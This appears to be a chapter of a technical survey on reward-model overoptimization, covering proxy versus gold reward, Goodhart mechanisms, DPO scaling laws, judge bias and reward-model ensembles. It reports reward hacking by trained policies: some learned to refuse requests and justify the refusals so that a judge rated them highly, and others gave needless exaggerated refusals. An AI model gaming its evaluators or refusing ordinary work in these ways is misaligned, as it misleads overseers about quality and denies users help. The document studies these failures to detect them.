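The gap between proxy and gold reward can widen throughout a run in which the answers keep improving. Its size is therefore not a reliable measure of exploitation, although Gao and colleagues suggest that it indicates how far the policy exploits the proxy.

The simplest case is a proxy that equals gold reward plus random noise. Call the gold reward X and the noise Z, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected gold reward of an answer whose proxy reward is x:

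E[X | X + Z = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. This is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of X from X + Z, and for normal variables the line gives the expected value of X exactly. If the noise has the same variance as the quality, the slope is one half. An answer that scores 4 on the proxy, where the average is 0, then has an expected gold reward of 2. The other 2 points are expected noise, so in this case optimisation favours quality and noise equally.

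For comparison, suppose a proxy has a blind spot. Its scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 over the initial policy's answers. They equal the gold reward for the lowest-scoring 90% of answers, but the top 10% have a gold reward of 0. The average gold reward under best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) · 0.9^(n+1). The table shows the results of best-of-n with each proxy.

| n | KL (nats) | Noisy proxy: proxy reward | Noisy proxy: gold reward | Blind spot: proxy reward | Blind spot: gold reward |
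|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The gap widens at every step with both proxies. With the noisy proxy, more samples always give better answers, though the improvement is about 30% smaller than selecting by gold reward would give. With the blind-spot proxy, answers get worse beyond three samples, and by ten they are worse than with no selection. The gap shows that proxy reward overstates quality in both cases, but only the direction of gold reward shows which policy is getting better.

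*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler example, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus a constant. The two rank all answers identically, so best-of-n with this proxy cannot systematically lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' method already removes this gap by centring the scores.

Rescaling can also remove the gap that noise produces. In the example above, halving the proxy's scores makes each score equal to the expected gold reward, which closes the gap without changing which answers are selected. Gao and colleagues' calibration tends to shrink a noisy proxy's scores in the same way, because smaller scores then match the gold model's probabilities better. They interpret the difference between the slope of proxy reward and α as the effect of noise. If the calibration worked as intended, though, it should already have removed most of that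 effect, so some of the difference may have another source.

### Wider gaps without worse answers

Gao and colleagues found a case in which the gap between proxy and gold reward widened without the answers getting worse. They ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. When they added one, policies at a given KL divergence earned more proxy reward but the same gold reward. The penalty's only effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early, because the policy settled at a smaller KL divergence. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

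Gao and colleagues also compared PPO with best-of-n. They plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL, because the two methods use such different amounts of KL. At first, PPO had the larger gap, since it needed a greater rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward. But PPO's gold reward eventually peaked higher. A developer who chose the method with the smaller gap early on would therefore have picked best-of-n, which had the lower maximum gold reward.

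*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows that a large gap between proxy and gold reward can involve little actual harm. The paper trains language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. In a run trained on medical questions and scored on a different medical test, both rewards rose until gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240. Proxy reward kept rising to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Gold reward therefore ended at about 28%, only about 3 points below its peak. In a run on science questions, it fell 22 points from its peak. The medical run did overoptimize, but the fall in gold reward gives a fair idea of the damage, while the size of the gap would exaggerate it.

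If proxy reward is still rising, a fall in gold reward is stronger evidence of exploitation than a wide gap between the two. If both fall together, the policy is failing to increase the reward it is trained on, and unstable training is the more likely cause. If proxy reward rises while gold reward stays level, the gains come entirely from the reward model's errors, which counts as proxy exploitation even though the answers have not become worse.

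### What makes gold reward turn down

Gao and colleagues relate their results to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished four mechanisms behind the law.

The noisy proxy in the table is an example of *regressional* Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, illustrates this mechanism with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes the mechanism as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Halving the noisy proxy's scores is a correction of this kind.

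*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike those on which the proxy and the goal were correlated, as with the blind spot. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length even when more text no longer helps. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

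*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their laws might not hold for models that can.

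If normally distributed noise were the only problem, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so either the noise was not normally distributed or another mechanism was involved. They attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. If larger reward models have fewer blind spots, this explanation fits the finding that β shrinks as the proxy reward model grows, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately.

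*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed and heavy-tailed error in the proxy reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. If the error is independent of quality and both are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's gold reward grow without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound. With heavy-tailed error, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while their gold reward is no higher than that model's. In rare cases, these policies give an answer whose proxy reward is far too high, and otherwise they behave as before. A small KL divergence is therefore poor protection against reward-model exploitation if the error is heavy-tailed.

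Kwa and colleagues also looked at answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected gold reward of these answers can rise at first, but it returns to the ordinary average as the threshold increases, because nearly all the highest scores come from huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top scores when the error has a heavy enough tail.

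Reward-model error that is independent of answer quality cannot push average gold reward below its starting value if the method favours answers with higher proxy scores, as best-of-n does. With such error, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of a high proxy score as a worse one. So if average gold reward under best-of-n ends up below where it began, the reward model's errors must depend on what the answers are like. In the table, this happens at n = 10 with the blind spot.

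Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts to see which kind of tail real reward models have. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score too highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise its average proxy reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. Heavy tails would allow a much larger gain for that much divergence. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but do not prove them. Kwa and colleagues also believe that error and quality are probably not independent in practice, so their reassuring theorem does not apply directly to real training runs.

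### The shapes a gold curve can take

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking as overoptimization, which they identify by whether gold reward rises or falls, not by the gap between proxy and gold reward. Their "hacking threshold" is the level of optimisation beyond which gold reward falls.

They describe the cause as a winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. In best-of-n, the highest-scoring answer is often one whose quality the proxy has overestimated, and this becomes more likely as n grows. The winner's curse also affects the noisy proxy in the table, but this isn't hacking, since the gold reward never falls.

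The paper's main theorem shows that, for best-of-n and some related methods, average gold reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The rise and fall is only one of these four possibilities, although the paper's abstract calls it "inevitable".

The theorem implies that if gold reward has clearly risen and then fallen under best-of-n, drawing more samples will not raise it again. If gold reward has fallen from the start, a developer cannot tell from the fall alone whether it will later rise. The theorem applies to averages, so it does not contradict the zigzag in the scores for the sponge riddle. It covers families of policies that shift probability towards higher proxy scores in a regular way. PPO updates a network's weights from noisy samples and need not follow such a family,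 so its gold curve could have several turns.

### Training without a separate reward model

DPO, the best-known direct alignment algorithm, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy. Since there is no separate reward model to exploit, one might hope that DPO avoids the problem.

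In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which differ in their loss functions. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the KL penalty. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

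Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model was more robust. Win rates fell less with IPO than with DPO or SLiC. Models with a weak KL penalty often performed best after only a quarter of the training data, so repeated passes over the same comparisons cannot explain the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the law. The quadratic in d is the form of the best-of-n law. The experiments confirm that win rates rise and then fall as KL grows, and that the square root of KL is a useful measure of distance, but they do not favour the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning law over the simpler quadratic in d.

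They also tested whether length caused the overoptimization, since DPO tends to make answers longer. When they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction, the trade-off between KL and win rate changed, but the model still overoptimized, possibly more than without the correction. Length is therefore at most one of the causes. It seems to matter most for smaller models and stronger KL penalties, where differences in length explained more of the change in probabilities.

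The gap between proxy and gold reward is of little use for methods such as DPO and SLiC. A DPO-trained model has an implicit reward, β · log(π(y)/ρ(y)), where π is the trained policy, ρ is the reference policy and β again sets the penalty for drifting from ρ. This reward comes from the policy itself, so it isn't an independent proxy score to compare with a gold one. For both DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking out preferred answers also had little or no relation to the model's win rate.

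Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to comparisons that leave too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a dataset contains two answers to a prompt, and each won one of two comparisons between them. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest when the trained policy does too. The trained policy can meet that condition by giving each answer 50%, or by giving each 1% and putting 98% on a third answer that appears in no comparison. In a small artificial task with a single comparison to learn from, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the training data. A policy can therefore narrow onto a bad answer because the data didn't rule it out, even if no reward model overrated that answer.

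### Peaks, finishes and incompatible scales

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a study of creative writing, shows how much a verdict can depend on when training stops. The study used language models as judges. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge chose between them, and the policy learned from the choice by DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. It agreed with the votes on 79% of the human-written story pairs kept for validation, but that figure does not measure its reliability on stories from a heavily optimised policy.

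The ratings are in Elo points, the system used for chess players, and are fitted separately for each judge. Because the scales differ, a story-writer with 800 points from the proxy judge and 600 from the gold judge does not have a gap of 200. Changes in the gold rating are still meaningful. In one run, a policy trained with a tuned 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it decides reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the untuned version of the same judge stood at 542. Comparing only the final policies would suggest that tuning had made the judge worse, even though the tuned judge had produced the higher peak.

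The study also found that a reward model's high accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent problems on the answers that optimisation produced, which is a reason not to infer safety from accuracy. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judges that answered at once led to policies with a higher peak gold rating. The two groups of judges had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause.

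### How the peak depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they could not fit a clean formula to the effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula in which the highest gold reward a policy can reach grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

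Their argument treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log N) above the mean when N is large. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, no method of learning from them can expect to do better than pick the best of those 2M. A KL budget of K imposes its own limit of σ√(2K), which accounts for the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where gold reward rises roughly in proportion to d. The smaller limit applies:

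gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all answers in the model that suit a given prompt. The practical advice is to increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward under best-of-n, with up to 8,192 samples on each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. More data therefore brings small gains, since a 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000,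 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The exact form is less certain than these percentages suggest. For the smallest proxies, plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square root fitted better. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of training prompts grew with M, from 2 to 1,000. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve. All the tests used best-of-n or a reweighting of sampled answers, and none trained a policy.

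The theory's ceiling on gold reward also explains only why the curve levels off, not why it then falls. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Under their assumptions, average proxy reward equals average gold reward for every policy that relies on those comparisons, so there is no gap and a larger KL budget never does harm. Gold reward can decline only if the proxy departs from this ideal, and the number of comparisons alone does not determine how far a trained reward model departs from it or on which answers.

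## Substitutes for gold reward in real training runs

Developers who train a model on real human preferences have no gold reward to plot. Collecting new human judgements at every checkpoint would be slow and expensive, so they use a held-out evaluator, which is a scorer kept out of training. It may be a second reward model, a larger reward model, a language model prompted to act as a judge, or a program that checks the answer. No evaluator can reveal an error that it shares with the proxy.

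*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the gold reward plus bias plus random noise. Its examples of bias include a taste for long answers and for flattery. To see what a held-out evaluator can detect, it helps to divide the proxy's error differently:

proxy reward = q + s + e

evaluator's score = q + s + f

Here q is the gold reward, s is the error both scorers make, and e and f are the scorers' individual errors. Since s cancels, the gap between the scores is e − f.

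Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of gold reward q, an error s that the evaluator shares, and the proxy's own error e. Let these be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 2, 1 and 1. An answer with a proxy reward of 4 then has an expected gold reward of 2, and each error adds 1 point on average. The evaluator scores the answer 3 on average, so the visible gap is 1 point, although the proxy overstates the answer's quality by 2. Because of the shared error, the evaluator's score can even rise while gold reward falls.

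| Held-out evaluator | Errors it may share with the proxy | Exploitation it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the other half of the data | Annotators' tastes, labelling instructions, pretraining | Padding, flattery or needless refusals that the labels favour |
| Larger reward model trained on the same data | All of these, plus individual wrong labels | Answers that score well because the labels are wrong |
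| Prompted language-model judge | Taste for length, flattery or a familiar style; pretraining | Answers that persuade language models without being good |
| Exact verifier | Usually none of these, but its tests may be incomplete | Faults in anything it does not check |

### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split Anthropic's preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one (the "train" model) and scored the policies' answers with the other (the "test" model). They repeated this with policies and test models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

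The train and test reward models' scores agreed closely early in every run and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. In the run Bai and colleagues highlight, the scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. They conclude that the policy had over-optimised against the train model, but the widening gap alone does not establish this.

The method detects errors that depend on which comparisons happened to fall in one half of the data. If annotators in both halves preferred long answers, both reward models will probably score long answers highly. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason their experiments are not conclusive.

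An earlier stage of the same project shows what such a check could miss. Many policies had begun to give the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimising for harmlessness. Annotators for the harmlessness data had chosen the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a sophisticated reply looks like. Both halves of a random split would have had this defect, so the test model might well have scored the repeated reply highly.

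*Dataset Featurization* (2025) applied a similar check to best-of-n, with reward models trained on separate subsets of two preference datasets. On HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues' project, the models' scores separated only at higher values of n. On SHP, they separated from about n = 4, which by the usual formula is a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats. The amount of optimisation that is safe on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much is safe on another.

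Splitting the data also leaves less for the reward model that guides training. Bai and colleagues' fit for helpfulness data implies that halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point at most. That is a small loss on ordinary answers, but the fit does not measure how much easier the reward model becomes to exploit.

### Larger reward models

Bai and colleagues also trained policies against reward models of the policy's own size and scored the policies with a 52-billion-parameter model. Policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly. A larger evaluator can reveal errors that arise because a small reward model cannot represent the preferences in the data well enough.

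A larger reward model cannot correct errors in its training data. If annotators rewarded flattery, it may learn their preference for flattery more accurately. In Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the larger model was right by definition because it had produced the labels. In a real run, a larger model has only learned from labels, as the proxy has.

Scores from larger test models also rose more steeply as policies improved, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. Some of that steepness could instead come from the scale of the scores, because a more confident reward model gives more widely spread scores. Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a held-out dataset, which removes differences in the starting point but not in the spread.

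### Language-model judges

A prompted judge does not use preference labels, so it can avoid the annotators' mistakes. It can also grade an answer criterion by criterion. *Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family and counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. These criteria show which parts of an answer the training judge overrates, and the resulting overclaim fraction measures by how much.

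*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of a panel of three judges from different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Measured against human graders in medicine and science, the individual judges reached macro-F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight) of 79.4 to 81.3, about as close as human graders come to one another. The training judge and the panel apply the same rubric, so a gap between their verdicts reflects only errors in applying it. If the rubric omits something important, a policy can neglect that and still satisfy both the training judge and the panel.

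Agreement between a proxy and a stronger judge can be badly misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, on its ratings, then used those judges to train policies. The usual overoptimization appeared when the smaller judges scored immediately, but when they reasoned before scoring, the policies earned high scores from the gold judge as well, including on test prompts.

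Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to refuse requests and justify the refusals in a way that the gold judge accepted. One such policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers had already added a rule against manipulative answers to the gold judge's prompt after seeing such answers in a preliminary experiment.

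A developer who plotted these runs would have seen proxy and gold reward rise together, the pattern expected of benign entropy reduction. One likely reason for the failure is that the reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, and so may have acquired its weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that this training was essential to the high gold scores. GPT-4.1 had no part in training, but it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so its agreement is weaker evidence about judges from unrelated developers.

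### Judges that favour models trained on related outputs

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the students against each other.

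Their score measures by what percentage each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%. The table shows results for students based on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original sources of data.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
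|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did contain signs of which student wrote them.

These figures come from supervised fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues instead trained students by DPO on the large models' preferences, which is closer to RLHF, the score was only 5.2%. They did not test reinforcement learning against a reward model, which gives a policy more opportunity to find outputs that a judge scores highly.

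A low leakage score does not prove that two judges are fair. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with both student models tested, which could mean that neither judge favoured its student or that both had the same preferences. A high score does not show which judge is biased, because one biased judge and one fair judge would also produce a positive score in a head-to-head comparison.

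Rewriting answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. But in a separate test against human labels, paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's bias towards related models. The most effective correction in that test estimated the bias on a held-out set and adjusted for it, which cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. A developer therefore needs some trustworthy judgements to correct a judge, since rewriting its inputs may not be enough.

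### Exact verifiers and noisy evaluators

On some tasks, a program can check the answer by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Length and flattery do not raise the score, but the program can still accept a correct number reached by faulty reasoning, or code that fails on a case outside the tests. Good results on these tasks also do not rule out exploitation on others, since a model that answers mathematics questions honestly may flatter users who ask for feedback on a poem.

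For other tasks, researchers often estimate a reward model's errors by subtracting a stronger evaluator's score from the model's. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how this can make reward models appear to share errors. Suppose four reward models score an answer with errors of 0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1 points, and the evaluator scores it 1 point too low. The estimated errors are then 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the evaluator's mistake looks like a large error shared by all four models.

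If a reward model's error is e and the evaluator's error is η, the reward model's measured error is e − η. Every reward model's measured error contains the same −η. If η is random noise with variance τ², independent of the reward models' errors, it adds τ² to the variance of each measured error and to the covariance of every pair. It does not change how much the reward models disagree with one another, so comparing them cannot reveal the evaluator's error.

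A second evaluator can remove this effect. If its error is η₂, and the first evaluator's is η₁, multiply the two measurements of the same reward model's error:

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If all three errors average zero and are independent, the last three terms average out to zero over many answers, leaving the true variance of e as the average product. The same calculation works for the covariance between two reward models. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true variance was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one evaluator whose noise variance was 1, and 0.623 with two.

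The correction depends on the evaluators' errors being independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. If the two evaluators share an error that the reward models lack, η₁η₂ no longer averages to zero, and the estimate is too high. If the evaluators and the reward models all overrate long answers, that error cancels from both measurements, and the estimate is too low. The second failure is worse for detecting exploitation because it hides an error that a policy could exploit. Afrin and Shihab suggest choosing evaluators that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a learned judge.

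Their test with real evaluators shows how hard it is to establish independence. They sampled eight answers per prompt from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored them with two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42. On solvable problems, the models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. On open-ended prompts, the rank correlation was −0.21, so the models tended to rank answers in opposite orders. At least one must have been a poor guide to quality on those prompts, but the correlation cannot show which, and there were no exact answers to check against.

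This experiment was small and used one small generator, so the exact values may not carry over to larger models. None of the generated programs passed the verifier for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so they all scored zero and could not be ranked. Only the simulation supports the two-evaluator correction.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to combine an exact verifier with a learned evaluator to get a guaranteed bound on the reward models' error on GSM8K. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. The bound was valid but uninformative, and they calculate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

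Noise in an evaluator's scores matters less for the average gap between those scores and the proxy reward. If the noise averages zero and is independent of the proxy's errors, it cancels out over enough answers, but any bias the evaluator shares with the proxy remains however many answers a developer scores.

### Agreement overall and agreement within a prompt

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels across a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this method on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average.

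Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones, and a judge whose scores track this difference will have a high overall correlation with the labels. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of that in the labels. These shares imply that agreement within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

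RLHF and best-of-n use only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Picking the response the judge scored highest out of four achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. This was partly because the judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of responses tied.

Landesberg then compared five judges on a smaller sample of 500 prompts.

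| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge did worse within prompts than overall. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher correlation than GPT-4.1-mini overall but a lower one within prompts, yet it still achieved slightly more of the possible improvement. The reference labels are themselves proxies for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, so GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it shares preferences with whatever produced them.

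Easy comparisons make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses to the main dataset, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though it was no better at separating similar answers. A policy late in training may produce mostly fluent, plausible answers, and a judge that can spot only obviously bad answers will be little help in checking it.

GPT-5 achieved 61% of the possible improvement on matched pairs when it compared two responses directly, up from 21% when it scored each alone. In a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. Landesberg tested only selection by fixed judges, not training, and notes that overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing whole models across many prompts. Averaging over prompts reduces a judge's random errors, so even a weak judge may track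 a run's checkpoints, but its bias towards certain answers will remain in the average.

### Requirements for a usable check

The evaluator has to be independent of the proxy in its labels, annotators, pretraining and any model whose outputs served as training data. A different name or developer is not enough to show this. On prompts with exact answers, a developer can test whether the evaluator and the proxy overrate the same wrong answers, preferably using answers from the optimised policy. The developer still needs to check the evaluator on open-ended prompts, where Afrin and Shihab's two reward models stopped agreeing.

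The evaluator should compare the reference and trained policies' answers to the same prompts. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model considerably overestimated the ratings people gave their policies. Much of the difference arose because people held new conversations with the policies, while the reward model scored single replies in existing ones. A developer who overlooked this would have blamed the whole difference on exploitation.

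Measuring a gap between scorers also requires a common scale. Afrin and Shihab set one by estimating each scorer's average and spread on data kept separate from training, search and final evaluation. Even a good scale does not improve a judge's rankings. In Landesberg's tests, recalibrating scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% but hardly affected selection.

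Finally, the evaluator used to choose a checkpoint must not also be used to report its quality. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the evaluator's errors on their average scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring checkpoint's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Scoring that checkpoint on new prompts removes the part of this error due to the choice of prompts. But an evaluator that overrates the checkpoint's style will overrate it on new prompts too, so detecting that error requires a different evaluator.

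## Disagreement among reward models

A developer can also look for reward errors by training several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same preferences and comparing their scores. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates should get lower scores from the others, and the disagreement would reveal the error. This check needs no new human judgements but, like a held-out evaluator, it cannot catch an error that all the scorers share.

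### How to build an ensemble

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a new layer that outputs a single score, and then train the whole network on comparisons. In a fine-tune ensemble, the members differ only in the random seed, which sets the new layer's initial weights and the order of the comparisons. They all start from the same pretrained model, so adding a member takes fairly little compute.

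In a pretrain ensemble, each reward model starts from a language model pretrained with a different seed, which controls the initial weights and the texts sampled from the corpus. This approach takes far more compute, because developers must repeat the pretraining for every reward model.

Fine-tuning alone can make reward models score the same answer differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman.

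The usual measure of disagreement is the variance or standard deviation of the members' scores for one answer. Another is the rank correlation between two members' scores for several answers to the same prompt, which is 1 if the two members rank the answers in the same order and −1 if one member's ranking is the reverse of the other's.

The variance of reward models' scores measures their disagreement only if the scores are on a common scale, because each model can add its own constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt. If one model scores two answers 1 and 2 and another scores them 11 and 12, their preferences are identical, but the variance of their scores for each answer is 25. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training comparison towards zero. Rank correlation avoids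 this problem because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the answers.

### Three training objectives

An ensemble produces several scores for each answer, and training needs one. The simplest choice is the mean. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Variance-penalised optimisation uses

mean score − λ · variance of the scores

where λ sets the price of disagreement. The table applies all three, with λ = 0.5, to invented scores from five reward models.

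| Answer | Gold reward | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Overrated by one member | 0.5 | 5.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.5 | −0.22 |
| Overrated by all members | 0.5 | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The answer that one member overrates scores higher than the sound answer under the mean, but lower under the other two objectives. All three objectives give their highest score to the answer that every member overrates.

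### Disagreement as a penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these objectives in a version of Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward and labelled the comparisons. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models in the main experiments each had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Coste and colleagues ran the experiment with clean labels and again with 25% of them flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

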